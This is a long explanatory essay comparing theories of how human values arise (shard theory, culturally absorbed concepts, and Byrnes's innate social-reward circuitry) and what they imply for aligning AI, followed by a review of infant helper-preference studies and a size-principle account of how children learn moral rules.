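3. The genome can't directly address the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner believes the last of these, and says that either the first or the last would be enormous news for AI alignment. If the genome contains a solution, developers could look for it. If it doesn't, people come to care about each other without an innate circuit that recognises thoughts about other people, and developers might likewise be able to shape an AI's values without locating its concepts. One reader replied that both could be partly true, because the genome might reach a few concepts by rough methods, with the rest learned.

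One possible objection to the argument is that concepts may form in predictable positions relative to each other, with edge detectors in one place, shape detectors a certain distance away, and the concept of a person further along. An innate circuit could then connect to the place where the concept of a person usually forms. Turner answers that brain functions are arranged very differently in people born blind, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place. If the circuit were an important cause of caring about others, people born blind would care less. They don't, so he concludes that the circuit either doesn't exist or doesn't explain much.

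That is a good argument against circuits that find a concept by its location. A critic pointed out that neuroscientists don't yet know how the brain's physical arrangement relates to the algorithm it runs, so a concept may still be accessible even if the map is different. The argument also doesn't apply to circuits that recognise a concept by other means.

Turner thought that possibility very unlikely, and put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4%. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he raised his estimate to about 8%, this time for the broader claim that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of mental event. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s debate about why newly hatched chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had attributed pecking to innate forces. Daniel Lehrman replied that it develops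 from movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling it innate only stops people from investigating further. Lehrman's argument is a good reason to look for the mechanism, but it hardly seems a reason to lower the probability, since the chick still pecks without being taught. All three figures are Turner's personal judgements, not calculations.

Part of the trouble is that "directly" is vague. Another reader suggested measuring influence instead. We can write a person's brain as *f*(*g*, *e*), where *g* is the genome and *e* is the environment, and let *h* be some feature of the brain, such as how much the person cares about strangers. Then we can compare two quantities:

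*I*(*g*; *h*(*f*(*g*, *e*))) and *I*(*e*; *h*(*f*(*g*, *e*)))

*I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one thing by knowing another. This is clearer, but it only measures differences between people. If everyone's genes made sugar equally pleasant, we would learn nothing from a person's genome about how much they like sugar, even though the liking is innate. A high figure for genes also wouldn't show whether the genes had addressed a concept or only adjusted a reward.

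### Ways round the wiring problem

Imprinting suggests that genes can produce a specific result without having to locate a concept such as "mother" in the brain. A newly hatched chick doesn't know what its mother looks like, but it has a crude innate circuit that responds to something like a large moving object that stays close by. In normal conditions, that object is nearly always a parent. For a short period after hatching, this circuit trains the chick's learning system on what to follow, and the chick learns to recognise its parent in far more detail than the circuit could. If a person or a glider is there instead, the chick may follow that, as we would expect if the circuit responds only to a rough proxy for a parent.

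The reader who raised this example thought empathy could develop in a similar way. Innate circuits might respond to other people's facial expressions, voices and pupils, and these responses could teach a child to recognise emotions and later to imagine them. Jealousy might build on attraction and on signs that the desired person is interested in someone else. People also get angry at inanimate objects, which could be the same sort of mistake as a chick following a glider.

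Turner replied that imprinting depends on things the animal can see, so the information was never inaccessible. He also asked what innate signal could reliably stand in for the thought that someone is cheating you, and could think of no plausible candidate. That is a fair challenge about cheating, but his reply about imprinting weakens his larger conclusion, because a crude signal that attaches nearly every chick to its mother has much the same effect as a gene for loving one's mother.

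Genes might also pick out a concept by its connections. Death comes after serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to do anything, so an innate process could select whichever learned concept best fits those clues, even if the match isn't exact. Defenders of Turner's argument objected that cultures understand death very differently, and that adults often have to tell children that it is bad and isn't just a long sleep. They think people fear death because it would end everything else they value. People would also hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, and evolution can't have prepared them for that. Their explanation of the fear of death seems better, since it needs no extra circuitry.

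A different reply is that animals sought food and avoided danger long before any of them had a cortex, and some organisms do so without neurons. When the cortex evolved, the genome already had circuits that tracked states such as hunger and fear, and it could connect the new learning system to them. The brain receives signals about the state of the body (*interoception*), and the cortex learns to predict these along with sights and sounds. Someone who merely thinks about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can feel their body react. On this account, the learned concept has come to predict an old fear response, and the genes only had to make that response unpleasant.

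Turner agreed that he should have said more about these older circuits. He still wanted evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts, and he didn't see how they would help explain love for one's family. The account shows how a learned thought could set off an innate reaction, but it is less clear on why the thought of a friend in pain should set off an unpleasant one.

On AXRP, Pope himself described an experiment in which genes seem to make use of something an animal has learned. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The rats were then injected with a substance that mimics severe salt deprivation. They immediately went to the sprayer, although they had only had bad experiences with it. Pope and Steven Byrnes both explain this by proposing that the genome sets up a predictor for the taste of salt. As the rat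 learns about its surroundings, the predictor comes to respond to the sprayer. When the body runs short of salt, an innate rule makes whatever the predictor responds to attractive. Pope calls this a learned pointer, and Byrnes has built a fuller solution to the wiring problem on the same idea.

Pope thinks the genome also influences people's values in other indirect ways. Babies' tendency to look at faces, for example, affects what they learn about, even though it isn't a reward. Genes might also make some people find a feeling such as awe more rewarding than others do, which could make those people more religious. Pope rejects the idea that the mind is a blank slate. His starting guess for any behavioural trait is that differences between people are about half genetic and half environmental. He thinks genes act mostly by changing the reward function, for example by making sugar more or less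 pleasant.

These concessions make the position more believable but less simple. Turner's argument limits what each innate circuit can detect, but not how many circuits there are. Hundreds of simple detectors and pointers, each for a different part of social life, would be compatible with everything he says about inaccessible information and close to what many evolutionary psychologists expect. Turner believes the real number is fairly small, but he would need other evidence to show it.

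### Values as a mismatch with the reward system

Most people don't want to *wirehead*, which means stimulating the brain's reward circuits directly. Yet if rewards shape people's values, we might expect people to want the rewards themselves. Pope thinks this mismatch is a clue to where values come from.

AI researchers use the term *inner misalignment* for a system that learns goals different from the ones its training rewarded. Pope thinks human values are a case of it. Turner gives the example of a circuit that rewards sugar on the tongue. Judged only by that reward, the best behaviour would be whatever keeps the circuit constantly active. But a child who has only set it off with lollipops learns to like lollipops, and another child might learn to like chocolate. Neither learns to want the circuit to be active, because neither was thinking about that when the reward came.

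The mismatch happens many times, so a person ends up with many learned goals that share one body. Pope suggests that these goals in effect bargain with each other, which would explain why human values are so varied, why they depend so much on childhood and why people reason about which new values to adopt. He also thinks that people satisfy more of their values as they gain power. Humans have driven many species to extinction, for instance, but he expects that few people with unlimited power would choose to continue. In a negotiation, larger total resources usually give the weaker parties more in absolute terms, even if their share shrinks. Whether the same is true of goals within one person depends on how conflicts between them are settled, and Pope accepts that weaker goals won't always be taken into account.

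Some readers objected to calling this "misalignment". They said that evolution selected rewards for their effects on behaviour and never needed animals to maximise them, so nothing has failed when people don't maximise them. Turner replied that an artificial agent that learns from rewards need not be trying to maximise them either. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since both sides accept that people's goals differ from what their reward circuits detect.

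A more serious objection is that the mismatch produced human values only by chance. Another learner with its own mismatch would be unlikely to arrive at the same values, and could end up with rich and varied ones that people would find worthless. Even if an AI went through something like human evolution, it might learn to care about other AIs and not about people.

Turner answered that he and Pope are interested in how one person's reward system gives rise to that person's values, not in re-running evolution and hoping for the best. If they understood the process well enough, they could tell which parts matter and reproduce those. He also doubts that the process is very fragile. He imagines a version of you who grew up with the rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. He thinks the two of you would mostly get along and could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with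 rabbits and another with spiders.

The example supports Turner's case less than it seems to, because it changes one minor reward and leaves the social ones alone. Two people who already care about others, and have similar amounts of power, can easily compromise about spiders. A more informative example would be someone who grew up with no reward for other people's company or happiness. Turner admits that his answer doesn't show how anyone would know the theory was correct.

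He and Pope are also optimistic because people differ a lot in how much they care about others. Picking the most caring person out of 1,024 takes only log₂(1,024), or 10, bits of selection, and that person would be much kinder than average. So a small change in the right direction might increase caring a lot. By contrast, people hardly differ in how well they can fly, which suggests that flying ability would be very hard to improve. But all 1,024 people have human genes and a human upbringing. The calculation shows that caring is easy to increase from that starting point. It doesn't show how to get a different kind of learner to the same starting point.

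On AXRP, Pope compared the choice to copying a painting. A camera captures the colours better than a second painter would, but misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Copying the process that made something can preserve features that nobody thought to measure. This is a good reason to study how values form, though the copy could fail if it leaves out parts of the process that matter, which may include innate social rewards that nobody has identified.

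### Values absorbed from culture

Beren Millidge agrees with much of shard theory but puts less weight on rewards. He thinks human values are mainly concepts people absorb from their culture, largely through language, and that these concepts are loosely linked to our innate drives. He calls the account highly speculative.

Millidge starts from the fact that innate rewards are strong when people lack food, water or shelter, and weak otherwise. Someone who has eaten and has a warm home gets little guidance from them, but still has to decide how to spend the day. Millidge thinks such a person falls back on asking what they *should* do, and gets the answer from the model of the world their brain has built by learning to predict things, including what other people say. Since people constantly talk about right and wrong, a child who learns to predict speech will also learn which actions people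 call good.

He describes the result as a kind of map, on which concepts lie close together if people use them in similar ways. The brain learns that some places on the map are good or bad, and it extends those judgements to nearby concepts. That would explain why political opinions come in bundles even when they have no logical connection. If people who share your view on one issue keep mentioning a second one approvingly, the two move closer together on the map and you begin to approve of the second as well. Propagandists can use the same effect by repeating a name alongside words that people already like.

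Having a concept of honesty doesn't make a person honest, so Millidge also has to explain how such concepts affect behaviour. Part of his explanation is ordinary reinforcement, because other people reward a child for acting on the values they approve of. He also proposes that the cortex can influence the brain's reward signals. We fear a real snake but not a photograph of one, which suggests that what we know can override a cruder innate reaction. In the same way, the cortex might attach rewards to abstract ideas such as justice and so train a person to pursue them. When this training is incomplete, or an innate drive is strong, people act against the values they profess.

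This account explains better than the story about juice why people can change their values after a conversation or a book, without any new reward from the senses, and why they often hold values that contradict each other. It also leads Millidge to disagree with Byrnes, who wants to understand the innate reward circuits deep in the brain. Millidge thinks the values we would want an AI to have are mostly in the concepts we learn from language. He sees an advantage for AI, which could learn the ideals people write down without acquiring the drives that lead people to fall short of them.

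Millidge's account is less convincing about how caring begins. Infants form attachments before they can talk, and many animals look after their young without language. The account also explains differences between cultures more easily than what cultures have in common, although he suggests that people everywhere need rules for living in large groups. Above all, praise can teach a child to be honest only if the child finds praise rewarding, and Millidge doesn't explain why children do. An innate liking for other people's approval would be a small addition to his theory, but much of what he attributes to culture would depend on it.

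## The case for a general learner guided by specific innate social rewards

Steven Byrnes thinks evolution built in a liking for other people's approval and a tendency to share their pleasure and pain. He agrees with Pope and Turner that most of the brain learns from scratch, but he thinks compassion and norm-following depend on particular innate drives. Nobody has fully described these drives, and he has spent several years trying to do so. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), he traces all human desires, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the innate reward function.

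### A brain in two parts

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of the same online series, Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to the learning subsystem, including the cortex, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. This subsystem's output is useless to the animal early in life, perhaps no more than random twitches, and improves only through learning. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares its innate rules to the dull part of a tax program that adds a form if the customer lives in California. In an animal, such a rule might produce goosebumps in the cold, or make food more rewarding and lower fertility when the animal is undernourished.

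The steering subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason squirrels and people learn such different things with fairly similar cortices. In his deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and a person gets one for high social status. Similarly, one learning algorithm can become very good at chess or at Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

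Each subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird. Its genes can't connect the escape reaction to the visual cortex, because of the wiring problem Turner described. The mouse therefore has a second, cruder visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which genes can connect to the escape reaction.

Byrnes supports the overall picture by comparing species. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He infers that flexible intelligence needs a large learning subsystem. This inference is reasonable, but the size of a region doesn't show how much structure it has at birth.

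### Following an injury through the circuit

The cortex learns concepts such as friend, colleague and insult, which the steering subsystem lacks, and stores them as patterns without labels. You might be thrilled to hear that one acquaintance finds you attractive and indifferent to hear the same about another, yet the cortex stores both facts as the same kind of data. The brain therefore needs a way to connect the right patterns to the right innate reactions. Cognitive scientists call this the *symbol grounding problem*, and Byrnes proposes a solution with four ingredients in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

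Suppose you are walking to the car with your friend Anna, thinking about dinner, when she shuts her fingers in the door. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to crude patterns of sound, shape and movement in her cry and her face. Byrnes proposes that all such detectors switch on a single signal in the steering subsystem. He calls this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species) flag, shortened here to "person flag".

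You can also be upset when someone phones to tell you about Anna's hand, although your detectors have nothing to respond to except the caller. Byrnes explains this with *short-term predictors*, small learning circuits mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict a particular reaction in the steering subsystem. A minimal version of such a learning rule is:

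Δ*w* = *η*(*s* − *o*)*c*

Here *c* is the strength of a signal in the cortex, such as one active when you think of Anna, and *w* is the strength of that signal's connection to the predictor. The predictor's output is *o* = *wc*, *s* is what the steering subsystem actually did, and *η* is the learning rate. If *w* starts at 0, *η* is 0.2, and the person flag comes on (*s* = 1) each time you meet Anna (*c* = 1), then *w* reaches about 0.89 after ten meetings. From then on, just thinking of her produces a strong output. Byrnes thinks this output can itself switch on the flag, so that the innate reaction extends to people who aren't there.

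But a predictor can also learn the wrong thing. You were thinking about dinner when Anna cried out, so a simple learning rule might link your alarm to the thought of pasta. Involuntary attention helps prevent this. The cry makes you turn towards Anna and think about her, so the predictor links the alarm to her and her hand. Byrnes adds that the brainstem can change the learning rate, *η*. When you only remember or imagine something, it sets *η* to about zero, so the predictor still gives an output but does not change. Otherwise, every quiet thought of Anna in her absence would count as evidence that the flag should stay off, and the link would fade.

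The last part of the mechanism is a brief simulation of what Anna feels. Your cortex contains a model of bodily feelings, which it normally keeps consistent with signals from your own body. Byrnes proposes that the person flag interrupts this link for a fraction of a second. The model then settles on the feeling that best fits your other thoughts. Those are about Anna's trapped fingers, so the model represents pain. A predictor that learned from your own pain responds to this. Because the person flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the predictor's output as a sign that someone else is in pain.

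Byrnes proposes that this predictor learns only when you are paying attention to your own body. If it kept learning while you looked at Anna, it would soon learn that your own hand was fine and stop responding to her pain. A separate predictor, which draws on what you see, learns how meetings with a person usually affect *you*. Having both predictors lets you find your boss stressful and also notice that your boss is stressed.

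The circuit needs only a learned association between Anna and pain, not empathy in the usual sense of imagining yourself in her situation. It works only for feelings, because the steering subsystem has innate signals for pain and fear but none for, say, a saxophone that Anna is looking at. Byrnes therefore predicts that social instincts can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think.

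### From another person's pain to a reward

Noticing that Anna is in pain doesn't yet make it bad. For that, Byrnes adds an innate setting that runs from friend to enemy. He also adds the momentary jump in alertness that a person causes, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. We can write his proposal roughly as:

reward = *a* × *f* × *p*

where *a* is the jump in alertness, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *p* is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem to suffer. With *a* = 2 and *f* = 1, Anna's pain (*p* = −1) gives a reward of −2. If she were an enemy, with *f* = −1, the same pain would give +2, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes expects the real setting to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other and not a single number.

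The negative reward stops when Anna feels better, so you learn to help. Over time you come to want her to be well, even when she isn't there. Byrnes's circuit also deals with a problem in Pope and Turner's account of friendship, which is explaining why people care about a friend and not just about the friend's smiles. The reward depends on how the friend seems to feel, given everything you know, so a smile from someone you believe to be miserable would bring little reward.

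Byrnes derives the wish for approval from the same circuit. The person flag comes on most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey". At those moments, the other person is nearly always thinking about you. Much of the time, then, the circuit is responding to how people feel *about you*, and you learn to want them to feel good about you. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

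| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see them as a friend | Approval reward | Sympathy reward |
| You see them as an enemy | Provocation reward | Schadenfreude reward |

Provocation reward is the pleasure of picking a fight. Byrnes has written less about the bottom row because he thinks it matters less for AI.

### What the two rewards should explain

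Sympathy reward is meant to explain why people help their friends and why "prevent suffering" appeals to them as a moral principle. It should also produce some bad behaviour, because helping a friend is only one way to end the unpleasantness of their suffering, and looking away is often easier. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, unimportant, an enemy or hardly a person. Byrnes sees this as one source of dehumanisation, and thinks the puzzle is why people don't look away every time. Part of his answer is approval reward, since people enjoy imagining how compassionate they would look to others.

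Byrnes uses approval reward to explain a wider range of behaviour, including why people seek credit, avoid blame, want high status, and follow the norms of people they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Imagining approval also gives a small reward, and Byrnes thinks this is what pride is. He suspects that many people imagine approval thousands of times a day, often without noticing. Approval reward would also help explain why people hesitate to break a rule when nobody could find out. The situation resembles earlier ones in which they were caught, and knowing that it is different doesn't immediately remove the bad feeling.

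One reader doubted that approval could explain why people punish those who break norms. If nobody had ever seen such a punishment, nobody would expect approval for one, so the practice could never start. Byrnes answered that anger starts for other reasons. For example, two sisters who want different dinners quarrel because each makes the other's evening worse. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at what they dislike. Someone who admires an honest friend can then show support for honesty by getting angry at a liar. This explanation is plausible, but Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out how a quarrel changes the friend-or-enemy setting.

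Another difficulty is that compassion and the wish for approval ought to rise and fall together if a single circuit produces both, but some people seem to have much more of one than the other. Byrnes replies that the balance depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to a person across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, will mostly learn to want approval. He predicts that people with generally weak alertness responses, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked. Until somebody does, the theory can fit almost any mixture of the two traits, so its account of individual differences is hard to test.

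### How much would evolution have to specify?

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes guesses that our innate drives related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) to describe, and adds that nobody knows what those lines are. Elsewhere he has suggested perhaps thousands of lines for all the innate reward circuitry, and millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. By those estimates, describing an adult's desires takes roughly a thousand to a million times as many lines as describing the innate rewards behind them.

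These are guesses, and they don't quite agree. In the discussion after the same essay, Byrnes put the *whole* reward function at dozens to hundreds of lines. Code of any length he suggests would probably fit easily in the genome, and so might even a large set of innate moral rules.

Pope and his co-author Nora Belrose argued that human drives are simple and that this is grounds for optimism about AI. Byrnes agrees that the drives are simple compared with a large trained network, but he doesn't see why this should reassure anyone who doesn't know what they are. He compares them to the reward function of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It received only +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but it learned enormously complicated judgements about board positions. Reversing the signs of that simple reward would have produced a program that was extremely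 good at losing.

The example shows that a short reward function can still determine most of what a learner ends up wanting, but not how precise that function has to be. One commenter objected that reversing the sign is an extreme change, and that brains may tolerate smaller differences well. Turner's example of someone who grew up liking spiders instead of rabbits makes a similar point. Byrnes would presumably reply that the rewards for other people's feelings are not a minor detail, which is true on his account. But he can't say how wrong the hundreds of lines could be and still produce a kind child.

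### What animal studies support

Biologists have good evidence that the steering subsystem is elaborate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay sympathetic to Byrnes, cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues catalogued the mouse brain's cell types. A disproportionate number were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there. However, those regions also control temperature, hormones and digestion, so we can't tell from the count how many of the cell types are involved in social life.

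Some hypothalamic circuits clearly regulate the need for company. In a study published in 2025, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard isolated mice of several strains and then reunited them with companions. The mice socialised more than usual after isolation, much as a hungry animal eats more, and some strains were more sensitive to isolation than others. In the preoptic part of the hypothalamus, one group of neurons was active during isolation and another on reunion. The two groups were directly connected, and they controlled the behaviour associated with needing company and with having had enough of it. The mice had to touch other mice to satisfy the need.

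This is strong evidence for an innate social drive that works somewhat like hunger. It also fits the idea that such drives rely on simple sensory cues, since touch is one. Byrnes had guessed that the person flag would be in the same part of the hypothalamus. But a mouse can need company without caring how its companions feel, and Byrnes thinks loneliness and compassion have separate circuits.

Studies of helping come closer to compassion. Also in 2025, Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science* that mice try to revive unconscious companions. A mouse placed with an anaesthetised or dead partner sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue if it stayed unresponsive. This helped to open the partner's airway and sped up its recovery. Mice did more of this for partners they knew, and stopped when the partner began to move. This apparently helpful behaviour depended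 on hypothalamic neurons that release the hormone oxytocin. But it was much the same each time, so it could be closer to a reflex than to a learned wish for the partner's recovery.

Rats show more flexible helping. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment by Cristina Márquez and colleagues, in which a rat chose between two arms of a maze. Both choices gave it food, but only one also fed its partner, and rats tended to choose that one. He also cites a 2014 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, in which a rat could free another rat from a tube by opening it from outside. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain later freed strangers of that strain but not of their own.

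The result with the fostered rats separates the motivation to help from the knowledge of whom to help, either of which might be innate. The rats learned whom to help from the animals they lived with rather than inheriting that knowledge. Byrnes would expect this pattern from an innate reward whose friend-or-enemy setting depends on experience. But Pope and Turner could say that the rats had learned to value a kind of companion that earlier rewards had made pleasant.

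Byrnes accepts that neither rat experiment requires his circuit. A rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, with no simulation of its feelings. He also couldn't find any evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, which his circuit might lead one to expect. (They do attack each other, but that can be reflexive.)

The idea that learned knowledge can feed into an innate reward has better support, though it comes from research on birdsong rather than kindness. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises until it can copy it. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to how close each note comes to the remembered one. The same circuits suppress these signals when the bird sings to a potential mate. So an animal can get rewards from comparing its behaviour with something it has learned, and the reward can depend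 on who is listening. This makes Byrnes's general design more believable, but it gives no reason to think that people have his particular circuit for compassion.

### Which parts are speculative

Byrnes is most confident about the division into two subsystems, the innate detectors and the predictors. He also feels good about his newer account of attention and simulated feelings. He calls his proposed circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the person flag or the friend-or-enemy neurons in a human brain. He doesn't have a full account of what turns somebody into a friend, and he thinks other instincts, such as a wish to be feared, need their own circuits. He likes the simplicity of explaining compassion and approval with one circuit, but says there could just as well have been several.

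*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest preprint of the theory, still presents it as a sketch. The preprint combines many existing neuroscience findings and reports no new experiment. The Asterisk essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", and its author, who has favoured a related idea since 2016, thinks testing the theory would take very large brain-mapping projects. Byrnes suggests starting smaller, by finding the brainstem neurons that detect faces, tracing where their signals go, and studying each destination as a candidate for the person flag.

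### Where Byrnes parts from the other two positions

Byrnes agrees with evolutionary psychologists that people have innate machinery for social life, which evolved because it helped our ancestors, but he disagrees with many of them about what it does. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher, writes in *Innateness in Mind* that contemporary nativism is mostly about *learning mechanisms* specific to one subject, with innate structure and content. Mikhail's moral grammar is an example. Byrnes thinks the subject-specific content is in the rewards and in the signals that direct attention and learning, and that the cortex comes to understand fairness or honesty through the same kind of learning it uses for everything else. He also rejects the evolved instinct for self-deception that some evolutionary psychologists have proposed, and thinks approval reward can produce a flattering self-image without it.

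Byrnes's disagreement with Pope and Turner is narrower. All three think genes can't locate a learned concept by its position in the cortex. But Turner thought an innate circuit that detects thoughts about other people was very unlikely, and the person flag would be such a circuit, or close to one. The flag avoids the problem of locating concepts genetically because the predictors find the relevant ones during a person's life. On Turner's trilemma, Byrnes thinks evolution solved the problem of inaccessible information and engineers could copy the solution. He also objects to calling the reward circuitry crude, since he thinks it is intricate, though much less so than the desires it produces.

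They also disagree about what sustains a value. Pope and Turner think a shard can sustain itself by leading a person back to the situations that strengthened it, while Byrnes thinks a desire soon fades unless it keeps predicting reward. If people were kind only because kindness had been rewarded in their home town, they might stop being kind after moving to a city where it wasn't. A defender of the simpler account replied that particular habits would change after such a move, but the general disposition would survive because being nice to people is rewarded nearly everywhere. That could explain kindness towards people who can return it, but it is less convincing for kindness towards those who can't, such as a stranger one will never meet again. For those cases, Byrnes can point to a reward that comes from the stranger's relief itself.

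The positions therefore make different predictions about a child who lacks the innate social rewards but learns normally and has a loving family. Byrnes would expect the child to understand other people's feelings and the rules of good conduct, but to use that understanding mostly for other purposes. If general learning and ordinary rewards are enough, a good upbringing should still produce a fair amount of real concern for others.

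## What infants, children, twins and brain injuries show

Mikhail's argument for a moral grammar depends on children getting too little moral evidence for a general learner to work with, and Byrnes's account depends on innate differences changing the values people end up with. Psychologists can partly test both ideas. Experiments with infants and studies of how people learn rules help show how much evidence a learner needs. Studies of twins, early brain injuries and unusually callous children help show what happens when the innate equipment differs.

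### Do babies prefer helpers?

If six-month-olds, who have had no lessons about kindness, already favoured those who help others, general learning would have trouble explaining it. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept slipping back. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the baby the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies had no such preference when the shapes pushed an inanimate object. In a further test, they preferred a helper to a neutral shape, and a neutral shape to a hinderer.

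The team took this as evidence that judging others by their behaviour is a biological adaptation. In *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, Hamlin went further and proposed an innate moral core that stays essentially intact for life and limits what later experience can teach.

Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber in the original show bounced when it reached the top, and babies like bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the eyes of Scarf's climber didn't point towards the top, so babies may not have understood what it was trying to do. When she pointed its eyes uphill, babies chose the helper even without the bouncing. Her reply is reasonable, but it means that the preference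 depends on details as small as where a puppet's eyes point.

Other laboratories then had trouble finding the preference at all. In another of Hamlin and Wynn's shows, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped it. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues tried twice to repeat this result in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015). In their two attempts, 62.5% and 50% of infants chose the helper, neither reliably different from chance.

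The largest test is *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a 2024 study by the ManyBabies project that Hamlin helped to run. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months on the hill scene, and 567 gave usable results. About 49% chose the helper. In the version with an inanimate object, about 56% chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The team concluded that the preference in this scene is weaker or develops later than researchers had thought, or doesn't exist.

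This result should count for much more than the original one. In 2007, 26 of 28 babies (93%) chose the helper. With a few hundred babies in the helping condition, chance would move the new result by only about six percentage points either way. That rules out a true rate near 93% for this version of the scene, as well as the rate of roughly two in three that a 2018 review of earlier studies had reached. According to the show notes for *Episode 32* of It's Innate, a podcast about child development, Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in her laboratory, though not online.

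Yet Hamlin also co-led the most striking recent study on the other side. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested 90 five-day-old babies. Each baby saw two videos of faceless grey balls, shown side by side. In one, a ball approached another ball or helped it up a slope. In the other, it moved away or pushed the second ball down. In the non-social versions, the second ball never moved by itself, so it looked like an object. The researchers measured how long the babies looked at each video over two trials of up to a minute each.

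| What the babies saw | Time on approaching or helping | Time on avoiding or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approaching or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach or avoid, social | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| Approach or avoid, non-social | 30.6 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 8 of 18 |
| Help or hinder, social | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| Help or hinder, non-social | 31.6 seconds | 37.5 seconds | 6 of 18 |
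| Help or hinder, social, repeated | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*, Hamlin says the result could reveal something important about human nature. It might, since five-day-old babies have had very little time to learn what helping looks like. But each group had only 18 babies, and one research team tested them all. The team had planned to repeat the non-social version too, but the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns. In the first trial of the non-social version of the first helping experiment, the babies also looked longer at the ball that would count as the hinderer (22.8 seconds against 12.9). Newborns may therefore react to upward and downward pushes for reasons unrelated to helping.

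Even if the newborn result holds up, looking at something for longer isn't the same as liking it, and Geraci and colleagues accept that the babies' responses may be social without being moral. Newborns are known to be drawn to faces and to become distressed when they hear another newborn cry, and they may also tend to watch friendly interactions. That tendency would give a general learner more experience of such interactions, but it would be far less than a grammar of moral rules. Byrnes, Pope and Turner all allow for innate biases of this sort.

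### How a few scoldings can single out a rule

The poverty-of-stimulus argument depends on the claim that the scoldings older children get fit too many rules for them to find the right one without innate help. It doesn't require babies to have any preferences.

Shaun Nichols and colleagues answered this in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) with an idea from research on how children learn words. Several rules may fit the same examples, but they don't all predict them equally well. A narrow rule makes each example it covers more likely than a broad rule does, because it has fewer cases to spread its predictions over. This is the *size principle*. If the examples are a random selection from the cases a rule covers, then

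*P*(examples | rule) = (1/*size*)ⁿ

where *size* is the number of kinds of case the rule covers and *n* is the number of examples.

Suppose a child is working out a rule about a shelf. The narrow rule forbids *putting* toys there and covers 4 kinds of case. The broad rule also forbids *leaving* toys there that someone else put down, and covers 8. The child sees five scoldings, all for putting. Under the narrow rule, the probability of those five examples is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Under the broad rule it is (1/8)⁵, or 1 in 32,768. The evidence favours the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If the broad rule were in force, about half the scoldings should have been for leaving toys there, so five in a row for putting would be as unlikely as five heads in a row.

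The child's earlier expectations also affect the result. A child who began by thinking the broad rule ten times as likely as the narrow one would end up favouring the narrow one by only 3.2 to 1. A single scolding for leaving a toy would rule out the narrow rule, however many examples had come before.

Nichols's team taught adults made-up rules through examples of violations. When every example involved somebody doing something, people took the rule to forbid doing it, but not allowing it to happen. When an example involved allowing it, they adopted a broader rule that forbade both. The team also found that in recordings of parents talking to young children, nearly all the corrections concerned things the child had done. Ordinary scolding might therefore be enough to teach children the distinction between doing and allowing, which some nativists regard as innate.

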